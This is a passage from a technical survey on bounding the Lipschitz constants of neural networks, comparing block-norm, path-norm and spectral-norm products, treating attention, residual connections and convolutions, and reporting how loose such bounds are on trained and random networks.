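The smaller norm is still a valid Lipschitz bound for Euclidean distances, by the averaging argument for the F1-norm, but not for 1-norm distances. For example, a neuron with $w=e_1$ and no bias that feeds $D$ outputs with weight 1 each has norm $\sqrt D$, but changing the first input coordinate by 1 can change the outputs by a total of $D$. So one cannot put the new norm into Parhi and Nowak's 1-norm inequality. Using the new norm requires Euclidean distances at both the input and output of the block, and therefore at the input of the next block.

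## Multiplying the block norms into a bound for the whole network

The single-block inequality of Parhi and Nowak uses the 1-norm for both the inputs and the outputs of a block, so blocks can be chained without any conversion. Let $f = f^{(L)}\circ\cdots\circ f^{(1)}$, where every block has a finite Radon-domain BV2 norm (summed over its outputs, as before). Then

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_1 \le \Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^L \|f^{(\ell)}\|_{\mathscr R\mathrm{BV}^2}\Big)\|x-y\|_1 .$$

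This follows from the composition rule, because each block's norm is at least as large as its Lipschitz constant.

### A network with two blocks

Here is a small network on which to compare the different bounds. Block A has two inputs and two outputs, and block B has two inputs and one output:

$$A(x) = \big(\rho(0.6x_1+0.8x_2),\; \rho(-0.8x_1+0.6x_2)\big),$$
$$B(z) = \rho(z_1)-\rho(z_2).$$

Each neuron in block A has input weights of length 1 and an output weight of 1, so the path norm of A is 2. The other terms of the norm measure how far the values at $e_1$ and $e_2$ are from the value at 0. Since $A(0)=(0,0)$, $A(e_1)=(0.6,0)$ and $A(e_2)=(0.8,0.6)$, these terms add 2, and the norm of A is 4. Block B also has path norm 2, and $B(e_1)=1$ and $B(e_2)=-1$ add 2, so its norm is also 4 and the product bound is $4 \cdot 4 = 16$.

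The true constant is much smaller. Block A never outputs a negative number, so the ReLUs in block B change nothing, and the network computes

$$f(x)=\rho(0.6x_1+0.8x_2)-\rho(-0.8x_1+0.6x_2).$$

The network is steepest where both neurons are active. The gradient there is $(1.4,\,0.2)$, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.4 for the 1-norm and $\sqrt2$ for the Euclidean norm. The bound of 16 is about 11 times too large.

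All of that looseness comes from replacing each block's constant with its norm. Multiplying the constants adds none here, because in the 1-norm block A has constant 1.4, block B has constant 1, and the network's constant is exactly their product.

Multiplying only the path norms gives $2\times2=4$, which is a valid bound here because neither block has a skip connection. Merging the two matrices where the blocks meet tightens the bound further. The new bound multiplies the absolute weights along each route from the first layer of neurons to the output, counting the first weight vector by its Euclidean length, and then sums these products over all routes. This sum bounds the Lipschitz constant because the gradient at any point is a sum over the active routes. Parhi and Nowak prove that it never exceeds the product of path norms. In the example the merged matrix is the identity, so each neuron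 of A feeds only one neuron of B. Two of the four possible routes therefore have weight zero, and the sum is 2.

### The norms must match where blocks meet

The output norm of one block must be the input norm of the next. If these norms differ, the product of the block constants can be smaller than the network's true constant and so fail to bound it. In the example, block A has constant 1 with the Euclidean norm on its inputs and outputs, because it is a rotation followed by ReLUs. Block B has constant 1 with the 1-norm on its inputs. The product is 1, but the network's true constant is 1.4 or $\sqrt2$, depending on the norm for $x$.

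Multiplying by a conversion factor repairs a mismatch. The 1-norm of a vector with $m$ coordinates is at most $\sqrt m$ times its Euclidean length, so a joint with two coordinates contributes a factor of $\sqrt2$. The bound is then $1\times\sqrt2\times1=\sqrt2$, which happens to be exact. A joint with 1,000 coordinates would contribute a factor of about 32, and in a network with ten such joints, that factor would appear in the product ten times.

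The norm at a joint is otherwise a free choice, but it affects how tight the bound is. With the 1-norm on the network's input, using the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm or the ∞-norm between A and B gives bounds of 1.4, 1.41 and 1.6, respectively.

### Products over layers with learned activations

Aziznejad and colleagues cut the network into layers and allow every neuron to have its own activation, which training can reshape. Neuron $n$ of layer $l$ computes $\sigma_{n,l}(w_{n,l}^\top x)$. Their Theorem 1 holds for every $p$-norm. Let $q$ satisfy $1/p+1/q=1$, so that $q$ is ∞, 2 or 1 when $p$ is 1, 2 or ∞. With the $p$-norm on inputs and outputs,

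$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{l=1}^L \Big(\max_n\|w_{n,l}\|_q\Big)\Big(\sum_n\|\sigma_{n,l}\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2}^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When $p=\infty$, the second factor is the largest activation norm in the layer.

The proof begins with one neuron. Its activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most its BV2 norm, and Hölder's inequality bounds the change in $w^\top x$, so

$$|\sigma_n(w_n^\top x)-\sigma_n(w_n^\top y)|\le\|\sigma_n\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2}\,\|w_n\|_q\,\|x-y\|_p .$$

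We bound the whole layer by replacing $\|w_n\|_q$ with the largest such value in the layer, raising both sides to the power $p$, and summing over the neurons. Composing the layers then gives the theorem.

Their Proposition 3 is a second bound, for Euclidean distances only:

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F\,\sum_n\|\sigma_{n,l}\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2}.$$

Here $\|W_l\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The proof uses the same bound for each neuron. A vector's Euclidean length is at most the sum of its absolute coordinates, so the layer's output moves at most $\sum_n\|\sigma_n\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2}\|w_n\|_2$ times as far as its input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most $\|W\|_F$ times the square root of $\sum_n\|\sigma_n\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2}^2$, and that square root is at most $\sum_n\|\sigma_n\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2}$.

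Proposition 3 is never tighter than Theorem 1 with $p=2$, since both of its factors are at least as large. Its advantage is in training, where weight decay already penalises the squared Frobenius norm. Aziznejad and colleagues prefer the plain sum of activation norms because it favours activations with few kinks.

### The versions side by side

Written as an ordinary layered network, the example has three weight matrices: a rotation, the identity and the row $(1\;\,{-1})$. Their spectral norms are 1, 1 and $\sqrt2$. Each of the two hidden layers has two ReLUs, and each ReLU has a BV2 norm of 2. The output layer's activation is the identity, which has norm 1.

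| Bound | Norm on inputs | Value | True constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radon-domain BV2 norms (Parhi and Nowak) | 1-norm | 16 | 1.4 |
| Path norms of the blocks | 1-norm | 4 | 1.4 |
| Theorem 1 (Aziznejad and colleagues), $p=1$ | 1-norm | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| Theorem 1, $p=2$ | 2-norm | 11.3 | 1.41 |
| Proposition 3 | 2-norm | 45.3 | 1.41 |
| Spectral norms | 2-norm | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The spectral product is exact here, partly because the matrices happen to be rotations and identities, whose norms multiply without adding slack. It also avoids two sources of slack in Theorem 1. First, the BV2 norm counts each ReLU as 2 although its Lipschitz constant is 1, which adds a factor of 2 per hidden layer. Second, the activation factor can grow with the width of the layer. For 1,000 ReLUs it is 2,000 when $p=1$ and about 63 when $p=2$, but only 2 when $p=\infty$. For $p=\infty$, the matrix factor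 is the largest row sum, which is the ordinary operator norm for the ∞-norm.

One can also bound a network with learned activations without Theorem 1, by multiplying each matrix's spectral norm by the largest Lipschitz constant among the activations that follow it. For a piecewise-linear activation, the Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. If all activations in a layer have the same BV2 norm, this bound is never worse than Theorem 1 with $p=2$, but Theorem 1 can be better when one activation is much steeper than the rest. The BV2 norm is useful mainly because it turns the shape of an activation into a penalty that training can minimise.

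The Radon-domain norm applies to blocks of unlimited width because it depends on the block's function, not on any weight matrix. For example, the Euclidean length of a two-dimensional input is an equal mixture of neurons pointing in every direction, with total weight $\pi$. No finite ReLU network computes this function exactly, because it is curved. But its Radon-domain BV2 norm is finite, $\pi+2\approx5.14$, so it can be a block in the product.

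### Blocks that do nothing

The identity on $d$ coordinates has Lipschitz constant 1 in every norm. As a block it has no kinks, so its path norm can be zero, because the skip connection alone can compute it. But each of its $d$ outputs changes by 1 between 0 and one of the points $e_k$, so its Radon-domain BV2 norm is $d$. A chain of $L$ identity blocks therefore gets the bound $d^L$. With ten coordinates and five blocks, the bound is 100,000, although the network's Lipschitz constant is still 1.

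This looseness comes from the affine terms, which add up all the coefficients when the largest column sum would be enough. Let $C$ be the matrix with entries $f_m(e_k)-f_m(0)$. Keeping the column sum in the single-block proof gives

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le\sum_m\mathscr R\mathrm{TV}^2(f_m)+\max_k\sum_m|C_{mk}| .$$

This quantity is never larger than the norm, and it equals 1 for the identity. In the two-block example it is 3.4 for A and 3 for B, so the bound falls from 16 to 10.2. The bound is still loose because of the kinks.

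### Biases, residual connections, pooling and convolutions

Most networks contain parts other than dense matrices and activations. The product bound can include any part with a finite constant.

Biases do not affect the spectral product, but they can affect products of BV2 norms, because those norms include the function's values at fixed points.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving $x+\varphi(x)$. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so the constant here is at most $1+\operatorname{Lip}(\varphi)$. Because of the added 1, the bound for a deep network can be large even when each branch $\varphi$ has a small constant. For example, 100 residual blocks whose branches each have constant 0.1 get a bound of $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$. The bound also ignores cancellation between $x$ and $\varphi(x)$. If $\varphi(x)=-x$, the output is always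 zero, but the bound is 2.

Luo and colleagues extend the rule to any network without loops whose parts add their inputs' contributions. Their bound multiplies the constants along each route from input to output, then adds up these products. Two consecutive residual parts with branch constants $a$ and $b$ have four routes, which give $1+a+b+ab$. If a network splits into consecutive sections, bounding each section and multiplying the bounds gives the same number. Every route through the network combines one route through each section, so the sum over routes factorises, as in $1+a+b+ab=(1+a)(1+b)$. Luo and colleagues suggest this method and describe it as significantly tighter, but its advantage is that it avoids listing the routes, and 100 residual parts have $2^{100}$ of them.

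When two parts receive the same input and the network places their outputs side by side, the Euclidean constant is at most $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$.

Pooling shrinks an image by replacing each small window of values with one number. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value, has constant 1 in all three norms if the windows don't overlap. With overlapping windows, one pixel can change several outputs. If each pixel lies in at most four windows, the constant is at most 4 for the 1-norm, 2 for the Euclidean norm and 1 for the ∞-norm. Averaging over non-overlapping two-by-two windows has constants 1/4, 1/2 and 1, respectively.

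A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across its input. It is a linear map, so its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of the full matrix, in which the kernel appears once for every position. The norm of the kernel alone can underestimate this constant. For example, the kernel $(1,1,1)$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt3$, but convolving with it makes a long constant signal about three times as large, so the constant is close to 3. In the ∞-norm, the constant is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights feeding any one output channel.

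### Attention breaks the argument

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its self-attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. In the standard version, the weights come from dot products between tokens, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that sum to 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this version has no finite Lipschitz constant for any $p$-norm.

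Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token $i$ gives token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$, where $a$ is a learned constant. When $x_i=0$ all the weights are equal, and the output for token $i$ is the plain average. Moving $x_i$ slightly away from zero shifts weight towards the tokens on one side, and the output changes faster the more spread out the tokens are. Its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is

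$$\frac1N + a\operatorname{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. With $a=1$ and the tokens $0$, $10$ and $-10$, the derivative is 67. With $0$, $100$ and $-100$ it is 6,667. Since the spread can be arbitrarily large, so can the derivative.

One remedy is to bound the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) says this is not a significant limitation in practice, because the input space is finite. Bounded inputs guarantee a finite constant, but Kim and colleagues note that it may still be too large to be useful. They add that each attention layer receives inputs from a different range, which depends on the weights of earlier layers.

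Layer normalisation solves the problem of the changing range. This operation, which is unrelated to the layerwise norms above, rescales each token to a standard size. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, uses it to bound a whole transformer layer. Emadi measures a sequence by the root-mean-square size of its largest token. If that size is at most $S$, attention has constant at most

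$$\|W^O\|_2\sum_{h=1}^H\|W^V_h\|_2\Big(1+\frac{2dS^2}{\sqrt{d_h}}\|W^Q_h\|_2\|W^K_h\|_2\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the length of a token and $d_h$ is its length within each of the $H$ heads, which are copies of attention that run in parallel. The matrices $W^Q_h$ and $W^K_h$ produce the vectors for the dot products, $W^V_h$ produces the vectors to average, and $W^O$ combines the heads. The 1 accounts for changes in the vectors being averaged, and the second term accounts for changes in the weights of that average.

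This bound does not depend on the length of the sequence, because an average of tokens is never larger than the largest token. A bound by Castin and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues quote, uses Euclidean distances over the whole sequence and grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Converting between the two ways of measuring can introduce the same square-root factor, so Emadi's result limits the change in the worst-affected token, not the total change.

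Layer normalisation also has its own Lipschitz constant, which can be large. It divides by a token's standard deviation, so it greatly magnifies small differences between tokens whose entries are nearly equal. A small number $\epsilon$ inside the square root prevents division by zero, and Emadi bounds the constant by $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ times the largest learned scale. This bound is about 316 for the common choice $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and a scale of 1. For a layer with $d=1{,}024$, 16 heads of length 64, and every spectral norm equal to 1, the attention bound is 4,112. Multiplying by 316 gives a bound of about 1.3 million for the attention half of a single layer.

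The exact sensitivity of softmax includes a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how evenly the attention weights can be split into two groups. Emadi's bound replaces this factor with 1. In three training runs of 774-million-parameter language models, Emadi found that the median of a lower estimate of the factor stayed near 1 in every layer sampled, even as attention became more concentrated. The replacement therefore loosens the bound only slightly for at least half of the attention rows in those layers.

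Kim and colleagues instead change the attention, replacing the dot product with minus the squared distance between tokens after a linear map, and using the same map for both tokens. A token is then at distance zero from itself, so another token at distance $r$ gets a weight of at most $e^{-r^2}$ (up to scaling) and contributes at most $r^2e^{-r^2}$ to the spread. Distant tokens can no longer make the derivative arbitrarily large. With two different maps this fails, because every token might be far away and the weights must still sum to 1. Kim and colleagues' bound for the ∞-norm grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens. In a small character-level language model, switching from dot products to distances had almost no effect on accuracy, and using a single map reduced it slightly.

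Even when every part of a transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant, the product over the full network can be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention and residual connections, removed layer normalisation, and limited the weight matrices throughout training. They then bounded the whole network by adding and multiplying the constants of its parts. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. The model with this larger bound was far from its worst case on a batch of 393,000 tokens, where its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

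### One function, many products

The product bound depends on how a function is written as a chain of blocks. In the two-block example, the ReLUs in block B change nothing, so the same function can also be written as a single block with path norm 2 and affine terms $0.6+0.2$. The norm of that single block is 2.8, whereas the two-block product is 16. Inserting an identity block between A and B raises the product to 32.

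One can also change the product without adding or removing blocks. If A multiplies its first output by 10 and B divides its first input by 10, the network computes the same function, but the norms become 25.6 and 2.2, and the product rises to 56.3. More generally, any invertible linear map can be added at the end of one block without changing the function if its inverse is added at the start of the next. Although the Radon-domain norm is unaffected by rescaling inside a block, rescaling between blocks can still change the product.

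Parhi and Nowak define their training problem over lists of blocks rather than the functions those blocks compute. A penalty on the function alone would be ambiguous, because the function does not determine the blocks. The smallest product of block norms over all decompositions would depend only on the function, but computing it would require searching through all of them.

### Compositions that no single block can match

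The pyramid $\rho(1-\|x\|_1)$ from the previous section has an infinite norm as a single block, but its product bound is finite when it is written as a chain of two blocks. The block that computes $\|x\|_1$ has norm $3d$ and the block $t\mapsto\rho(1-t)$ has norm 3, so the bound is $9d$. The pyramid's true Lipschitz constant with respect to the 1-norm is 1.

Lee, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions*, prove a similar separation for a Fourier norm. Their Barron constant of a function on a ball of radius $r$ is the smallest value of

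$$r\int\|\omega\|_2\,|\hat g(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

over all functions $g$ that agree with it on the ball. Their example has $n$ inputs and is zero except in a thin shell around the origin, with radius of order $\sqrt n$ and thickness of order $1/\sqrt n$. The sharp rise and fall across the shell requires high frequencies in every direction, and the Barron constant grows exponentially with $n$. But the function depends only on the distance from the origin, so it is a chain of two simple steps: compute $\|x\|_2^2$, then apply a function of one variable. Both steps have Barron constants that grow only polynomially.

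The hard part of the proof is showing that the lower bound holds for every possible $g$, since a different choice outside the ball might have a smaller integral. Lee and colleagues multiply the gradient by a smooth function that vanishes outside the ball. The product is the same for every $g$, so its Fourier transform gives a lower bound that applies to all of them.

The separation carries over to Lipschitz bounds, because a Barron constant divided by the radius bounds the slope. On the ball that Lee and colleagues use, the product for the two steps is of order $n^5$ and the single-block bound is exponential in $n$, while the function's true Lipschitz constant is at most of order $n$. This result concerns the Fourier norm, which can be infinite for functions with a small Radon-domain norm, so it does not by itself prove the same gap for the norms of Parhi and Nowak, but the pyramid example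 does.

Lee and colleagues also show why the blocks' Lipschitz constants matter when approximating a composition. Suppose each of $L$ blocks has constant at most 1 and a network with one hidden layer approximates each to within $\varepsilon$. The error that reaches a block doesn't grow as it passes through, and approximating the block adds at most $\varepsilon$, so the chain is accurate to within $L\varepsilon$, apart from a small fraction of inputs. If the constants were 2, each block could double the error it received, and ten blocks could have a total error of $1{,}023\,\varepsilon$ instead of $10\,\varepsilon$.

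## Computing the bound on a trained network and measuring how loose it is

For a trained network, the usual form of the product bound is the product of spectral norms, which ordinary deep-learning software can compute even for large convolutions. Computing it and measuring its looseness takes five steps:

1. Merge neighbouring linear maps that have no activation between them. Batch normalisation in a finished network, for example, is a fixed rescaling and shift, so it merges with the convolution before it. By the composition rule, merging never loosens the bound.
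2. Compute the spectral norm of each remaining linear map.
3. Multiply these norms, including the constants of any activations, pooling and residual connections.
4. Compute the norm of the network's Jacobian at many inputs and keep the largest. This is a lower estimate of the true constant.
5. Divide the product by the lower estimate. The true looseness is at most this ratio.

### Power iteration

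For a small matrix, a singular value decomposition gives the spectral norm directly. For larger ones, the standard method is power iteration. It starts with a random unit vector $v$, repeatedly replaces it with $A^\top Av$ rescaled to length 1, and takes $\|Av\|_2$ as the estimate. This turns $v$ towards the direction that $A$ stretches most, because each step multiplies the part of $v$ along that direction by $s_1^2$ and every other part by at most $s_2^2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest singular values.

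The matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$ has spectral norm $3\sqrt5\approx6.7082$. Power iteration from $(1,0)$ gives an initial estimate of 5, then 6.672 after one step and 6.7078 after two.

The full matrix of a convolution is often too large to store. Scaman and Virmaux avoid building it. For a layer $f(x)=Ax+b$, the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|_2^2$ is $A^\top Ax$, so each step of power iteration needs only one gradient, which deep-learning libraries compute automatically.

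Power iteration approaches the norm from below, since $\|Av\|_2$ for a unit vector $v$ can't exceed the norm. If it stops too early, the product of the estimates may be smaller than the network's true Lipschitz constant, and then it isn't an upper bound. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 50 layers, the product is about 39% too low. An estimate that has stopped changing may still be too low. In the example above, starting from $(1,-1)$ gives $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ at every step, because that vector has no component along the most-stretched direction. A random starting vector almost always has some component along that direction, but if it is very small, the estimate can stall for a while.

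A guarantee therefore needs a method that approaches the norm from above. For convolutions, Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point to Gram iteration, which repeatedly squares $A^\top A$ and takes Frobenius norms. In the example, $\|A\|_F = 7.07$, $\|A^\top A\|_F^{1/2} = 6.729$, and $\|(A^\top A)^2\|_F^{1/4} = 6.7083$. Each value is an upper bound, so the iteration can stop at any step.

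### Finding a lower estimate

The Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs, so the norm at any single input is a lower bound. Power iteration works here too, and stopping it early still gives a lower bound because it can only underestimate the norm. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, take the maximum norm over the training data. They also tried comparing pairs of inputs directly, but this gave worse estimates, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of inputs.

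Computing Jacobians for large networks takes a lot of computation. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and the Jacobian at each one is a 1,000 by 150,528 matrix. Khromov and Singh calculate that computing all of them once takes almost as much computation as training the network, so they use subsets.

The product bound holds over the whole input space, of which training data cover only a small part. A simple way to probe the rest is to compute Jacobian norms of a copy of the ReLU network with all its biases set to zero. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) observe in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that removing the biases never increases the Lipschitz constant. Very far from the origin the biases hardly matter, so the original network behaves there like its bias-free copy. Any Jacobian norm of the copy is therefore also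 a lower bound on the original network's Lipschitz constant.

### How large the gap is

For a network with two inputs, a fine grid over the plane gives the true Lipschitz constant almost exactly. Scaman and Virmaux used such a grid to test the product bound on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on 15,000 points from a smooth random function.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | Steepest slope at the data | Steepest slope on the grid | Looseness of the spectral product |
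| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 6.77 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

As depth increased from 4 to 10 layers, the true Lipschitz constant grew by a factor of less than 3, while the product of the layers' spectral norms grew by a factor of nearly 600. The lower estimate from the data was always within a factor of 1.7 of the true constant. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the product was 4.5 million and the steepest slope found was 108.

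Khromov and Singh made the same comparison on much larger networks, which they trained without explicitly controlling the Lipschitz constant. For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, they used 200,000 ImageNet images and averaged over three training runs. The product exceeded the lower estimate by about 40 orders of magnitude. It was already around $10^{27}$ before training.

A gap this large could in principle mean that the lower estimate is very poor, so they checked it in several ways. On ResNet18, a smaller relative, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and evaluated a million mixtures of them. The norms rose by less than a factor of 2. Adversarially perturbed images, in tests on a smaller dataset, raised the estimate only slightly. They also trained a classifier with two inputs and three classes, for which they could sample the whole input region densely:

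| Estimate | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Largest Jacobian norm at the training points | 135.8 |
| Largest Jacobian norm at a million points across the region | 144.2 |
| Product of spectral norms | 389.1 |

The classifier was steepest near the boundaries between classes. Training points lie close to these boundaries, which explains why they give a good estimate.

These checks are good evidence that the lower estimate is accurate for inputs that resemble the data, but weaker evidence for the rest of the 150,528-dimensional input space, where the network could be much steeper. The product bound therefore overestimates how steep ResNet50 is on photographs by about 40 orders of magnitude, but it might be less loose over all possible inputs.

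Training makes networks steeper, and Khromov and Singh measured by how much on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. In a network with hidden layers of 256 neurons, the lower estimate grew 63-fold and the product grew 66-fold, so the ratio of the product to the lower estimate barely changed. In a network with hidden layers of 65,536 neurons, the lower estimate grew 40-fold and the product grew 10-fold, so the ratio fell by a factor of about four.

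They also trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and found that the Lipschitz constant first rose and then fell. Although the product was far too large, it peaked at about the same width as the lower estimate, near the point where the network could just fit its training data. The loss on unseen images peaked there too. Beyond that point, extra neurons seem to let the network fit the same data more smoothly. The pattern held for several other architectures and datasets. When they shuffled some of the training labels, the peak moved to wider networks, which makes sense because random labels take more capacity to fit.

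### Where the looseness comes from

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, trace the looseness to several causes and build a small network to illustrate each. They first show, in Theorem 2.1, that the product bound is exact for a single square matrix with an activation before or after it (apart from exceptional matrices, when the activation comes after). The proof picks an input where every neuron's activation has its steepest slope, so the Jacobian is that slope times the matrix.

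If a layer has more neurons than inputs, there may be no input that activates all of its neurons. For example, no input activates both neurons of $x\mapsto(\rho(x),\rho(-x))$, where $\rho$ is ReLU, and the bound is $\sqrt2$ although the constant is 1. But most of the looseness arises when an activation sits between two matrices.

The product of norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant when the direction one matrix stretches most does not come out pointing in the direction the next matrix stretches most. For example, suppose $W_1$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and $W_2$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. The product of their norms is 100, but each input coordinate is multiplied by 10 only once, so $W_2\,\rho(W_1x)$ has Lipschitz constant 10.

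Scaman and Virmaux estimate how much misalignment between consecutive layers loosens the bound when the directions are random. Let $u$ be the direction in which the first matrix's largest output points, and $v$ the direction that the next matrix stretches most. An activation between them multiplies each coordinate by a slope $\sigma_i$ between 0 and 1, so the best achievable alignment is the maximum of $|\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i|$. Setting $\sigma_i$ to 1 where $u_iv_i$ has one sign and to 0 elsewhere achieves this maximum, which approaches $1/\pi$ for random unit vectors in many dimensions. If each matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest, each activation therefore loosens the bound by a factor of about $\pi$, or about 97 in total for the four activations between five matrices. The loss is smaller when several singular values have similar sizes, because the next matrix then stretches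 more directions strongly.

Successive matrices can also undo each other's stretching. In Theorem 2.5, Kuang and colleagues consider a chain of square matrices, without activations, whose product is the identity. The bound is exactly 1 only if every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. This is because the inverse of any matrix $W$ in the chain is the product of the others, taken in cyclic order, so the product of all the norms is at least $\|W\|_2\|W^{-1}\|_2$, the condition number of $W$. For example, applying $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and then $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$ changes nothing, but the bound is 10. In this model, minimising the product of the norms while keeping the function fixed makes the bound exact, and Kuang and colleagues take this as a reason to penalise that product during training.

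**Inactive neurons.** Consider

$$y=\rho(1000x),\qquad z=\rho(-1000y).$$

The bound is $1000\times1000$, or one million. But $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always zero and the true constant is 0.

It can be hard to tell whether a neuron is inactive. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that computes

$$10^6\,\rho\big(b-a-\rho(t-a)\big),$$

where $t$ is the output of an earlier neuron and $a<b$. This is flat when $t$ is below $a$ or above $b$, and has slope of size one million in between. So the network is either extremely steep or completely flat, depending on whether $t$ ever lies between $a$ and $b$, which is NP-hard to decide in general.

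**Biases.** The spectral product ignores biases, so it has to hold for the worst possible ones. Take an even number $d$ of neurons with input weight 1 and output weights alternating between $-1$ and 1:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d(-1)^i\rho(x+b_i).$$

Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt d$, so the bound is $d$. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and $-1$, only half of the neurons are active when $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, all with the same output sign, and the constant is $d/2$. This is the ReLU case of Theorem 2.2, which also covers tanh. Theorem 2.3 shows the same dependence on the biases for sine activations, where a sum of $2d$ sine waves has constant $2d$ if they are in phase, but 0 if half of them are shifted by $\pi$.

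Biases can also reduce the true constant without any cancellation, by making different neurons steep at different inputs. The function $\tanh(x)+\tanh(x+10)$ has a bound of 2, but its two terms are steepest at points ten units apart, so the true constant is almost exactly 1. With $d$ such neurons, well separated, the bound is $d$ and the true constant is still about 1.

**Rescaling.** In an earlier example, rescaling one ReLU neuron raised the spectral product from 1.41 to about 10 without changing the function. More generally, every ReLU network has equivalent networks with arbitrarily large product bounds (Theorem 2.4). Unlike the other causes of looseness, rescaling has nothing to do with the function, and much of its effect can be removed after training.

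### Randomly initialised networks

Mathematicians have worked out how the true Lipschitz constant grows in networks with random weights, such as those at the start of training. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, study ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, one output and $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons. The weights are independent normal variables with variance $2/N$, except in the last layer, where the variance is 1. Without biases, each hidden layer then preserves the squared length of its input on average.

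For one hidden layer, they prove that the Euclidean constant is of order $\sqrt d$ with high probability, whatever the biases. For deeper networks, they show that it is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt d$ if the width is at least a constant times $dL^2$ and the biases have symmetric distributions. Their upper bound is

$$C\,(3\sqrt2)^L\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}}\;\sqrt d ,$$

where $C$ is a fixed number. The gap between the two results grows exponentially with depth, which left open whether deep random networks really are that steep.

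Dirksen and colleagues show that, for very wide random networks without biases, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$, with matching upper and lower bounds. For the ∞-norm on inputs, it is of order $d\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. With biases drawn from a fixed normal distribution, the lower bounds still hold, and the Euclidean upper bound becomes $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln N})$ up to a constant factor.

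The product bound for the same networks grows exponentially with depth. In *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, Zhou and Schoellig (2019) use a standard result on random matrices to bound the expected spectral norm of an $n$ by $m$ weight matrix by $\sigma(\sqrt n+\sqrt m)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights. With $\sigma=\sqrt{2/N}$ and $n=m=N$, the bound is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, which is close to the actual norm when $N$ is large. Going from 1 to 20 hidden layers therefore multiplies the product by about 380 million, while $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ doubles.

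The theorem behind that comparison requires a width of at least order $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For 20 layers, $L^6$ is 64 million, so the result doesn't directly cover networks of ordinary size. The upper bound of Geuchen and colleagues covers ordinary widths, but it grows exponentially with depth, as the product does.

Zhou and Schoellig also use a lower bound, the spectral norm of $W_{L+1}W_L\cdots W_1$, which is the Lipschitz constant of the network with its activations removed. This bound isn't valid for ReLU networks, so it can't serve as the lower estimate in step 4. In the example with the inactive neuron, it gives one million when the true constant is 0. It also fails for random networks, because without ReLU each layer doubles the average squared length, so the norm grows like $2^{L/2}$ and eventually exceeds the constant that Dirksen and colleagues derive.

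### Tightening the bound without retraining

Kuang and colleagues compared three bounds on the same trained network, a ReLU classifier for MNIST with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs:

| Method | Bound | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| The same after optimal rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE, a semidefinite method | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

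Rescaling lowered the bound by 18% and ECLipsE lowered it by 33%, so rescaling achieved more than half of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time.

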